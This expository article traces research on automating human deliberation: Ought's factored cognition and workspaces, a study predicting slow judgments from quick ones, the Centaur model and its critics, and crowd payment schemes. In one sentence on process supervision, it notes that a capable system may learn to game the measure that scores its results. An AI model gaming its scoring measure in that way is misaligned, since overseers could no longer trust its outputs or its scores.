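# Using Machine Learning to Automate Parts of Human Deliberation

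## What it means to automate deliberation

People deliberate when they reach a judgment through extended reasoning, research or discussion rather than at first glance. Juries deliberate over verdicts, for example, and doctors over diagnoses. Automating deliberation means training machine-learning models to carry out some of its steps, or to help a person carry them out. Much of the early work came from Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, and its collaborators at the University of Oxford.

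The field's basic contrast is between a fast judgment, which a person gives after seconds, and a slow judgment, which the same person gives after minutes or hours of deliberation. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) limits fast judgments to roughly 30 seconds. It classifies judgments by how long they take and whether they draw on outside information, not by the mental process involved, so a quick piece of analysis still counts as fast.

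### A claim about jobs in Ohio

In 2010 Rob Portman, a candidate for the US Senate, ran a television advertisement with the line "Since the $800 billion stimulus passed, Ohio's lost over 100,000 more jobs." Koff (2010) examined the claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*, and Evans and colleagues later used a version of it as a sample question. Most readers can immediately guess whether the claim is true from what they remember of the recession and what they think of campaign advertisements. To know, they would have to do roughly the following:

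1. Clarify the question. Congress passed the bill on 13 February 2009 and the president signed it four days later, so the starting month is clear enough, but "more" could mean more than before or more than expected. The claim may also carry a second one. PolitiFact noted that Portman's campaign had been linking the job losses to the bill in a way that suggested the bill had caused them.
2. Split it up. How many people had jobs in Ohio in February 2009, and how many when the advertisement ran? Would the losses have been larger or smaller without the bill? This step is decomposition: splitting a question into sub-questions whose answers together answer it.
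3. Find evidence for each part, such as official employment counts. The campaign had earlier used a figure of 150,000 lost jobs, which is itself a reason to ask where the numbers came from.
4. Weigh the evidence.
5. Check the result, and decide whether to stop. The checklist that Holan wrote for PolitiFact's reporters ends with the question "What else?", a prompt to think of places not yet searched and people not yet asked.

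Weighing is harder to define than the other steps. Koff later checked a different Portman claim, that federal employment had risen substantially since the stimulus, and found that it had risen by less than 1 percent. He rated the claim False because he did not consider so small a rise "substantial". He got the percentage from employment tables, but to reach a verdict he also had to judge what a reasonable listener would take the word to mean.

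### The machine-learning terms

In supervised learning, a developer gives a program many examples, each pairing an input with the right output, and the program adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs are close to the right ones. The examples could be thousands of politicians' statements, each with a fact-checker's verdict. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned more, without being shown right answers to copy. Such a program might try different web searches and earn a reward whenever its final verdict agreed with the fact-checker's.

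A language model is a program that predicts text. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller, both then at Ought, gave the example "The dog chased the". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned a probability of 12% to "cat" as the next word, 6% to "man" and 5% to "car". During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the correct piece more likely. Many tasks, including summarising and answering questions, fit this form because a user can phrase them as text to complete. A language model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

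Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a well-calibrated checker gives each of a hundred statements a 70% chance of being true, about seventy of them will be true. Calibration matters a lot when a model takes many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step chain without a mistake in only about 36% of cases, if its errors are independent. This is why there is interest in abstention, where a model leaves a step to a person or another tool when its confidence is too low. Evans and colleagues hoped for algorithms that "know what they know", meaning algorithms that are confident where they have found a real pattern and suitably uncertain elsewhere. They did not expect the algorithms of 2018 to predict slow judgments accurately in every case.

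### Why thinking is unlike Go

Ought's *Our Mission* predicts that machine learning will transform any area with plentiful data and a measurable goal, but doubts that thinking is such an area. It compares thinking with the board game Go, where the task is to choose a move from a position, the data are recorded games between people, and the goal is to win.

Deliberation has no equally obvious task to automate. When someone is checking the Ohio claim, it is unclear what input a program should take from them, or whether it should return a verdict, a search query, or a doubt about the word "more". Ought treated this as a question of how to structure the exchange between person and machine.

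Deliberation is also recorded less completely than a game of Go, where the record includes every move. A published fact-check gives the claim, the verdict and a tidied account of the reasons, but most of the work of reaching the verdict happens in the checker's head. Ought thought that the algorithms of the time could not reconstruct that work from its inputs and outputs.

The third gap is the objective. A game of Go ends with a winner, but people think in order to make plans or understand something, and the benefit may come years later or never become visible. Fact-checking has the same problem, even though a program can compare its verdict with a professional's. As Evans and colleagues pointed out, the professional verdict is just an especially slow judgment by an expert. The program is therefore being compared with more deliberation, which someone had to pay for.

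The gap in objectives looks like the most serious of the three. MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program described in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without any human games, because each game ended in a clear result and the program could learn from its own play. A clear objective can thus make up for missing data, but the reverse is much less obvious. Language models are some evidence for this. They learn from an enormous stock of written argument, which eases the data problem. Yet Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), written after GPT-3 appeared, still warned that imitating human text would probably not take models far beyond human ability, and that reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which long-range questions do not give. Reasoning models have since shown that reinforcement learning can achieve a great deal on problems whose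 answers a program can check, but a program cannot check whether the stimulus caused Ohio to lose jobs.

### The answers of 2018

In a talk he gave several times in April and May 2018, published as Ought's *Factored Cognition*, Andreas Stuhlmüller proposed something to fill each gap.

He chose question-answering as the task. He argued that nearly any other task fits this form, as long as a question can refer to outside material such as a book or a table of employment figures.

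For training data, he proposed recording what people do in workspaces. A workspace is a written record of a question, notes, sub-questions and answers that both people and models can read. A cognitive action is one small step taken in it, such as adding a note, asking a sub-question or replying. *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) had already suggested training models on such actions. Suppose the workspace holds Portman's claim and a note of the date the bill became law, and the checker next asks how many people in Ohio had jobs that month. The workspace before she asks is the input, and her question is the correct output. Together they form an ordinary example for supervised learning.

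People who must write down every small step, with limited context, think differently from people left alone. Stuhlmüller accepted this because he wanted to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse, whether or not they reason that way in daily life. He also saw that the approach might fail, and his example was the kind of case considered here, judging whether a politician's statement is true. People making this judgment, he observed, seem to make small updates to an opaque internal picture and use rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words, and anything they cannot put into words will be missing from the record.

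Stuhlmüller proposed that the system's objective should be to choose the cognitive actions that people would endorse after deliberation. This makes the standard depend on the deliberation that the system is meant to improve, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won regardless of what the players believe. In the Ohio case, the trainers score a proposed step by asking whether people would approve of it after thinking it over. An early version might propose comparing February's job count with September's, and the reviewers might agree. If a later version helped them notice that the figures don't account for seasonal hiring, they would reject the step they had approved.

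Stuhlmüller called this a "weird loop" and saw an opportunity in it, because the training signal might always stay one step ahead of the best current system, much as a Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The analogy is imperfect, since the rules of Go decide who wins each game. If a system's help misled its reviewers, their approval would shift too, and nothing in the loop itself would reveal the mistake. Stuhlmüller left open whether such a system, run at very large scale, would behave chaotically or settle into much the same behaviour from any careful starting point.

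The rest of the plan had two parts, making deliberation explicit and then automating it. In the first part, different people would answer the sub-questions, each spending perhaps fifteen minutes and seeing only their own piece. Factored cognition is the research question of whether hard thinking can be split up this way into small, meaningful pieces. Amplification makes a person or model more capable by letting it put sub-questions to copies of itself or to other models, as if the checker could send the Ohio questions to several duplicates of herself and combine their replies. This gives better-informed answers but is slow. Distillation, the core of the second part, trains one fast model to give the answers the slower, larger process would give.

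### Imitating, assisting and supervising

A model can take a step in the checker's place or help her take it. To imitate her, the model predicts what she would do, such as which search she would run next, and developers score it by how often it matches her. To assist her, the model offers something useful, such as an employment series she did not know about, and developers score it by whether her verdict improves. Imitating her well may not help her, because a perfect imitation of a hurried checker runs the same hurried search, while a good assistant may suggest searches she would never have thought of.

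Ought expected its software, Elicit, to take over more of the deliberation over time. According to Ought's 2020 account, Elicit began as a forecasting tool in which users supplied nearly all the thoughts and the software stored them and did the arithmetic. Later versions would suggest factors, sub-questions and eventually whole decompositions, while the user would "play evaluator". That saves labour only if people can judge suggestions they did not come up with. Ought argued that users could check parts of a piece of reasoning even when they could not evaluate the whole.

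A separate choice is whether to train or check a system only on its final result (outcome supervision) or on its reasoning steps (process supervision). With outcome supervision, a developer would compare the model's verdict on the Ohio claim with PolitiFact's and adjust the whole model to make the two match. The model might then learn that attack advertisements tend to be misleading, and reach its verdict without using a jobs table. In the version of process supervision that Ought described for question-answering, the developer trains one model to write search queries, another to pull out relevant passages and a third to condense them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. Ought placed WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system, between the two because it keeps the separate steps but learns which queries lead to final answers that people rate highly.

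Ought favoured process supervision because it works where outcomes are unavailable, and for safety, since a capable system may learn to game whatever measure scores its results. But Ought acknowledged that in vision and language research, models trained end to end on results had replaced the earlier structured systems and performed much better.

### Ought from 2017 to 2023

Stuhlmüller published the proposal on cognitive actions on 23 February 2017, and by the end of that year he and his Oxford collaborators were presenting a second project, on predicting slow judgments. In July 2018 Ought (2018) reported two prototypes for working on trees of questions, Mosaic and Patchwork, but only informal single-user tests of factored cognition. It conceded that the slow-judgment project had taken a great deal of labour and produced little scientific gain. Ought (2019) reported larger experiments, with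 more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week. It had also begun to test whether language models could split up questions, with 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. In an experiment published in January 2020, people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time (Ought, 2020). They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, though the results varied with how Ought combined their judgments. By then the experiments had ended, and Ought turned to building Elicit. Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* marked the turn to language models, with features that let users define a small research task with a few examples and apply it to thousands of publications. By 2022, according to Byun and Stuhlmüller, researchers used Elicit mainly for reviewing literature. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit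 corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which had raised $9 million and, by Elicit's own count, had more than 200,000 users a month. Ought's board expected the non-profit to do very little for the next few years.

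## Predicting a considered judgment from quick ones

Developers could also train a model to predict the conclusion of deliberation without reproducing the steps. Given the Ohio claim, the model would output the probability that a particular person would assign to it after an afternoon of research, without doing any research itself. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the examples take a very long time to produce. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives five hours of thinking and research as a plausible figure for one example, so a thousand would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

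Evans and colleagues tried to make data collection easier by gathering many fast judgments and only a few slow ones. They compared human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever the user stops it and gives better answers the longer it runs. If people's first guesses point in roughly the right direction, a model can learn a good deal from them. Fast judgments are also easy to collect, and websites hold enormous numbers of them as clicks and likes.

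A model trained only on fast judgments would learn to predict first impressions rather than considered judgments. A student choosing a video lecture can tell in seconds that the sound is bad, but may need hours with the sources to discover that the content is wrong. Evans warned in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, that a system optimised for easily obtained signals might do well at first but would eventually diverge from what people want on reflection. Training therefore includes slow judgments as well, so that the model can learn when first impressions mislead.

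His worked example was Mitt Romney's claim that he had cut the size of the Massachusetts government as governor. Alice gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, then 40%, 20% and 25% as she gets more time, and 0% after long research. Bob starts at 55% and rises to 70%. The model has to predict Alice's final 0% from a table of these estimates that is missing most of the slow judgments.

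### Two games and an app

The researchers needed questions on which a quick guess is informative but thinking helps, so they chose two kinds. In the Fermi task, named after back-of-the-envelope estimation in physics, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has more than 12 million people and the angle is far larger than 2 degrees, so the answer is no. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true. They could search the web during this task but not during the Fermi task, where looking up the quantities would have made the questions trivial. In both tasks, people answered with a probability.

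A pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, measured how judgments changed with more time. According to Evans, accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest. On Politifact it rose only from 56% to 65%, and even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Participants also became much more confident with more time. The researchers scored judgments by squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. On Politifact this error tended to rise with more time, because participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

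Paying people also caused trouble, because Evans and colleagues could not find an incentive scheme that stopped workers from entering 50% every time without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. For the main study they used volunteers, who played three games on a web app called ThinkAgain. Ought promised the players feedback on their accuracy and calibration. Two of the games covered Fermi problems and political fact-checking. In the third, researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was to their own work, a question with no objectively right answer, but too few people played for the data to be usable. Ought later discontinued the app, but the code repository for *Predicting Slow Judgments* still holds the questions and human responses for the other two games.

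Each player answered the same question three times. On Fermi, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds for the slow one. On Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Players could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took less than half a minute.

The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. But only a third of the Fermi judgments were slow, an average of fewer than three per question, and the median player in each task answered just five questions.

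### Scoring a prediction

The study writes a judgment as h(q, u, t), where q is the question, u is the person and t is the time period: 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. The value is the probability that the person gave. A hat marks the algorithm's prediction, ĥ(q, u, t). If T is the set of question-and-person pairs held back for testing, the algorithm tries to minimise

(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

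where the sum runs over all the pairs in T. In words, the score is the average squared gap between the slow judgment that someone gave and the one that the algorithm predicted for them.

Suppose three people are asked whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and their final probabilities are 5%, 30% and 85%. An algorithm predicts 20%, 40% and 60%. The errors are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25, and their squares are 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0625. The average of the squares is the score, about 0.032. Perfect predictions would score zero. The whale's actual weight doesn't affect the score, because the algorithm is predicting what each person concluded.

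To imitate a project that could collect only a few slow judgments, the researchers hid many of them from the algorithms during training. Light masking kept the slow judgment for only 10% of the question-and-person pairs, and heavy masking for only 3%. For every slow judgment in the test set, the researchers also removed the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and in 80% of cases the fast one as well. The algorithms therefore usually had to predict a person's slow judgment from other people's answers and from that person's answers to other questions, without seeing that person's fast judgment on the same question.

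### The algorithms and their results

Most of the baselines came from collaborative filtering, a family of methods that recommends films by comparing a viewer's ratings with other viewers' ratings. Here, questions replace films and probabilities replace ratings.

- Nearest neighbours predicts a judgment from the closest matches in the data. The researchers entered Alice-when-fast and Alice-when-slow as if they were separate people, so the method had no notion that one came before the other.
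- Singular value decomposition (SVD) summarises each person and each question by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a prediction. It treats time the same way.
- Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each person and question, but uses a neural network to turn them into a sequence of judgments over time. A linear version forces that sequence to follow a straight line.
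- Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression ignores who gave each answer. It pools all the answers to a question and fits a trend over time.

The researchers added three reference points. One always guesses 50%. The "Clairvoyant" model has access to the correct answer and predicts that everyone will give it with full confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" also has the correct answer, but predicts the average probability that people give to true statements or to false ones, whichever applies. The table shows mean squared errors, where lower is better.

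| Method | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
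| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The best method cut the error of constant guessing by 29% on Fermi and by 10% on Politifact. In percentage points, hierarchical regression on Fermi typically missed by about 31, compared with 37 for a program that always outputs 50%. Evans and colleagues had expected the neural methods to do well because they model people, questions and time together. But on Fermi these methods barely beat constant guessing, and the linear version did worse than constant guessing under heavy masking.

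One result does support the original idea. Hierarchical regression on the Fermi dataset kept about 60% of its advantage over constant guessing when only 3% of the slow labels were left. But the quick and slow labels in this dataset were nearly the same, which makes it easy to replace slow labels with quick ones.

### Why the right answer was a bad prediction

The Clairvoyant model, which knows the truth perfectly, came last, and the whale question shows why. An adult blue whale weighs well over 50,000 kg, so the statement is false and the model predicts 0% for everyone. That is close to the answer of the person who said 5%, but the squared error is 0.7225 for the person who said 85%. The average squared error over the three people is 0.272, while guessing 50% would have given 0.122.

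When a method predicts one number for everybody, its error is the variance of people's answers plus the squared distance between that number and their average answer. In the example, the variance is about 0.112 and the average answer is 40%, so predicting 0% adds 0.16 to the variance, while predicting 50% adds 0.01. People are still unsure after four minutes of thought, and some end up confidently wrong, so a method that predicts they will be certain and correct describes them poorly. Clairvoyant Mean corrects for this by predicting the typical level of confidence.

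On Politifact, Clairvoyant Mean beat every method that lacked the correct answers. The researchers took this to suggest that a strong language and reasoning model that could work out the truth for itself could improve on their baselines. But knowing the correct answers was not enough to do best on Fermi, where hierarchical regression and SVD beat Clairvoyant Mean when they had all the slow labels. These two methods used other people's answers, so they could exploit the fact that some questions fool nearly everyone, which can't be inferred from the correct answer.

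### What went wrong with the data

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground because its fast and slow judgments were too alike. In the pilot, only 12% of Politifact answers moved from one side of 50% to the other in the second time period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and where that research gradually improves answers, because people will not put in extra work that seems unlikely to help.

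Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. When the researchers ranked players on half of the data and checked their scores on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences, since it predicts a person's answers from those of similar people. With a median of five questions per player, the algorithms could hardly learn which players were similar. The answers also carried little information, since players chose from 20 probability levels and often picked one near 50% or 100%.

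The remaining problem was that each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for any algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The researchers tried language models, but these overfitted: they memorised the small training set instead of learning patterns that carried over to new questions. This seriously undermined the project's purpose, because a program that relies on other people's answers is useless for a question that nobody has answered yet.

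The project had set out to avoid modelling the individual steps of deliberation, but as one remedy the report proposed recording them, by asking people to write out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. Evans had already listed scratchpads and search histories among the data he wanted next. The later slide deck *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* again raised the idea of "ultra detailed data" and described the alternative, building more structure into the neural network, as "the usual (doomed?) fallback".

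### What language models changed

By 2025 the shortage of data and the inability to read the question looked much less serious. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues described Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments that they had rewritten as plain text. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 choices per participant. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. The training counted only errors in predicting participants' responses, so it did not teach the model to reproduce the instructions.

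The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured the probability that Centaur gave to each choice these people made. They took the negative logarithm of each probability and averaged the results over all choices. On this measure, called the negative log-likelihood, lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

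Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data. The one closest to deliberation tested logical reasoning with items based on the US law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, which corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 19% and 15%. Scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not directly comparable, but Centaur is clearly some way from reliably predicting what a person will conclude.

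Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict how long people took to respond. Binz and colleagues fitted statistical models to nearly four million response times, on the principle that people take longer when their response is harder to predict. Models based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 77% for the specialised models. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The two findings may be compatible, since a model's uncertainty can track human response times even if the model doesn't behave like a person under time pressure.

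### Critics of Centaur

Several critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not successful explanation. These objections are strong against a theory of the mind but weaker here, because the 2018 project needed only good predictions. It matters more whether the predictions would stay accurate on new questions.

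*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best, but with the instructions deleted or replaced by an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the list of past choices. It was more accurate with the original text, so it did use the instructions to some extent, and Liu and Ding do not reject the general approach. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the sequence of responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Such patterns can't help predict a person's considered verdict on a new political claim, because there is no sequence of responses to extrapolate from.

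*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session. In one task, one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds switch without warning. A program that just repeats the last choice will predict a person well on almost every round, but if it plays alone, it keeps choosing the same option after the switch. When Centaur was fed its own choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Centaur also predicted people less well than a specialised model did on a card-sorting test outside its training data.

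The two groups disagree about Centaur's performance on the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people did (54.12 against 52.78) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the effect of having more turns. Both results could be right, because Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of best choices changed from turn to turn, while the points comparison averages over whole games. The turn-by-turn pattern is the more demanding test because the task was designed to measure that pattern.

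It is also unclear how much Centaur's special training added. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, described one of Centaur's key tasks, a game of two successive choices, to other language models without training them on it. Some came close to Centaur's fit. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable. It proposes using models like Centaur to generate artificial participants, provided that researchers keep calibrating them against human data that the models have not seen.

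### Considered judgments rather than immediate ones

Binz and colleagues did not build Psych-101 around pairs of fast and slow answers to the same question, so Centaur's scores don't show whether a model can solve the 2018 problem of predicting slow judgments from fast ones. Reasoning models might provide a shortcut, with a model's immediate answer standing in for a fast human judgment and its answer after a long chain of thought standing in for a slow one. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models the two kinds of human judgment this way.

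Researchers can test this shortcut. Psychologists commonly attribute biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number someone has just seen sways their judgment, to fast thinking that slower thinking can override. If the analogy holds, a model's biases should resemble people's and shrink as it reasons for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the limit on reasoning in four families of models and compared reasoning models with matched versions that do not reason. Of six biases, only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Four of the other five were in the opposite direction in every model tested. Longer reasoning can hardly reproduce the way a person overcomes a bias if the model did not have that bias in the first place.

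Earlier research cited in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) suggests that extra time may change people's answers simply by letting them suppress an immediate moral reaction, rather than by adding reasoning. The paper compares judgments about broken rules that people make under time pressure or after a forced delay with those of models given more or less reasoning effort. Paired answers from the same people are a better test of the analogy between human thinking time and model reasoning effort. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) uses a design close to ThinkAgain's, in which people answer each question first under time pressure and then again after reflection. It found that assigning personalities to the models made their reasoning more human-like.

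Deliberative polls provide slow judgments on political questions. Organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had language models play people with different political identities in a similar procedure. Gemini, Claude and Llama changed their stated views five to seven times as much as people did. A model could therefore match a group's initial opinions and still be badly wrong about what the group will think after reflection.

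*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using simulated citizens based on the records of real survey respondents. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the real panel's initial views nor how those views changed. Debating in groups of six did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning individually did.

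Opinion polls have no correct answers, which makes it hard to separate errors about people from errors about the subject. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) avoids this problem by using a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Players see cards with a letter or a number and must choose which ones to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number. The data cover 500 group discussions with 1,974 participants, who each recorded an answer before and after talking. They are similar in form to the 2018 dataset, with discussion in place of extra minutes. The groups of language models reached more agreement than the human groups had. This error would worsen the score of anyone predicting individual considered judgments, because squared error penalises a forecast of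 agreement for every person who still disagrees at the end.

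## Learning single steps of thought on a shared workspace

Stuhlmüller's 2017 proposal aimed to automate the thinking behind a person's judgment step by step, rather than predict only the final judgment. He called the approach dialog automation by learning cognitive actions (DALCA). He meant it for "analytic dialogs", conversations in which one side has to think hard between messages, as a doctor does with a new patient or a lawyer does when a client wants a plan of action.

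### What a transcript leaves out

Some developers of the time built dialog systems with reinforcement learning, describing each conversation by 5 to 25 hand-picked features, such as whether a customer wanted to book a flight or change one. Others trained neural networks on a thousand to a million recorded dialogs. Stuhlmüller argued that all these systems learned roughly the same function, which takes the transcript so far and returns the next message.

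Suppose a patient says she has been tired for two months, and her doctor replies, "Have you changed your diet?" Before asking, the doctor may have thought of four possible causes, ruled out two because of the patient's age, and looked at an old blood test. A transcript of the conversation leaves this thinking out, so a model trained on it has to learn the reasoning without seeing examples of it, and training corrects only its final reply. Stuhlmüller called this remote supervision. He thought reinforcement learning helped a little, because the system can try replies and observe the results, but that the feedback was still remote.

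He saw two related weaknesses in dialog systems. They could not tell whether their own replies were any good, so they had no principled way to decide when to stay silent or hand over to someone else. People who wanted to help could only write the whole next reply. Because people could not contribute just part of the thinking, the systems could be trained only on transcripts.

### The loop

DALCA moves the thinking between messages into a workspace, which Stuhlmüller pictured as an outline in the form of a tree, where any note can have further notes beneath it. A learned function, f, reads the workspace and chooses the next cognitive action. It can add, edit, move or delete a note, or it can choose a special action called WAIT. The program runs as follows:

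```
workspace = empty tree
repeat:
    action = f(workspace)
    if action is WAIT:
        do nothing until someone changes the workspace
    else:
        carry out the action on the workspace
```

Talking to the user is one of many actions the model can take. If the model adds a note beginning "@alice", the software sends the rest of the note to Alice and puts her reply beneath it. Alice doesn't see the other notes. An ordinary chatbot is the special case in which the workspace holds only the messages to and from the user.

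One of Stuhlmüller's examples was a conversation about where to go on vacation. A dialog of this kind might begin like this, with Alice's question "Where should I go on holiday in March?" already at the top of the tree:

| Step | Action | Taken by | Visible to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the note "Find out her budget, how long she has and what she enjoys" | Model | No |
| 2 | Look up Alice's internet address and add the note "Probably in Berlin" | Tool | No |
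| 3 | Add "@alice How long do you have, and what did you like about your last trip?" | Model | Yes |
| 4 | WAIT | Model | No |
| 5 | Reply "Ten days. I loved the walking in Madeira, but it rained all week" | Alice | Yes |
| 6 | Add the note "Look for hills with less rain, and compare March rainfall before suggesting anything" | Human helper | No |

A transcript of this exchange contains one example of what the system should do, the message in step 3. If a person had taken the model's steps, the workspace would contain four examples, from steps 1, 3, 4 and 6. Each would also be easier to learn. To learn step 3 from the transcript, the model would have to infer why someone would answer a question about destinations with a question about the last trip, but in the workspace the note from step 1 already gives the reason.

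### Knowing when to wait

At every step, a DALCA model decides whether it can do something useful. If it can't, it leaves the workspace to Alice, a helper or a tool, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to answer whenever the user writes. It can also post a question and wait for others to answer. Stuhlmüller thought the model should learn to pass calculations and database searches to specialised programs instead of doing them itself.

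He suspected that several people editing a workspace together could hold helpful conversations without any machine learning. People could therefore take every step at first, and the model could take over more steps as it improved. The system would be useful long before the model could handle a whole conversation alone.

The design lets the model abstain but doesn't teach it when to. Stuhlmüller mostly set calibration aside as a separate problem. Training the model to imitate people is unlikely to solve that problem, because their recorded WAIT actions show only when they had nothing to add. The model also needs to wait when a person would have known what to do but the model can't predict the right action.

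### A market for small steps

DALCA's main practical obstacle was that its training data did not exist. Recorded dialogs were easy to find, but they did not include the notes behind them. Stuhlmüller considered annotating a few existing dialogs with workspaces, but he mainly planned to pay a crowd to produce new dialogs.

Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes how this would work. People with questions would chat through a mobile app and could pledge money towards an answer. Helpers would browse the ongoing dialogs on a website, perhaps after signing a confidentiality agreement, and earn part of the pledged money by improving the workspaces. Programmers could also earn a share by writing bots that made useful edits. The helpers' edits would serve as training data, and the payments as rewards for reinforcement learning. The payments would also help bots decide when to abstain, since a bot could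 predict what an action would earn and act only if the prediction was positive.

The hard part is deciding how much to pay for each edit. *The Economics of Crowdsourcing* points out that when pieces of work are this small, negotiating a contract costs far more than the work itself. So does judging the work. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the example of someone who offers $100 for improvements to a Wikipedia page and receives about 500 edits, an average of 20 cents each. If assessing an edit properly takes $3 worth of somebody's time, assessing all of them would cost $1,500.

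Ought's baseline solution is to assess each contribution with a small probability ε. A contribution worth r earns r/ε if someone assesses it and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is therefore ε × r/ε = r, and the payment's standard deviation is r × √((1 − ε)/ε).

If one edit in fifty is assessed, an edit worth 20 cents has a 2% chance of earning $10 and a 98% chance of earning nothing. The average payment is still 20 cents, and the expected cost of assessing 500 edits falls from $1,500 to $30. But the standard deviation is $1.40, seven times the average payment. Someone who makes a hundred such edits would earn $20 on average but has a 13% chance of earning nothing. Ought accepted that real workers would dislike this gamble. It used the scheme to show that good incentives don't require assessing every edit, which leaves the narrower problem of making payments steadier without biasing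 them.

A learned predictor does the first of these and risks the second. The assessed edits become training examples for a model that estimates the value of the others from cheap signals, such as the author's past rewards and other people's votes. Assessed edits earn their assessed value and the rest earn the estimate. Suppose that the model undervalues useful deletions, putting them at 12 cents when they are worth 20:

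| Payment rule | Payment for a useful deletion | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every edit | 20 cents | 20 cents | 0 |
| Assess one in fifty and pay fifty times its value | $10 or nothing | 20 cents | $1.40 |
| Assess one in fifty and predict the rest | 20 cents or 12 cents | 12.2 cents | 1.1 cents |

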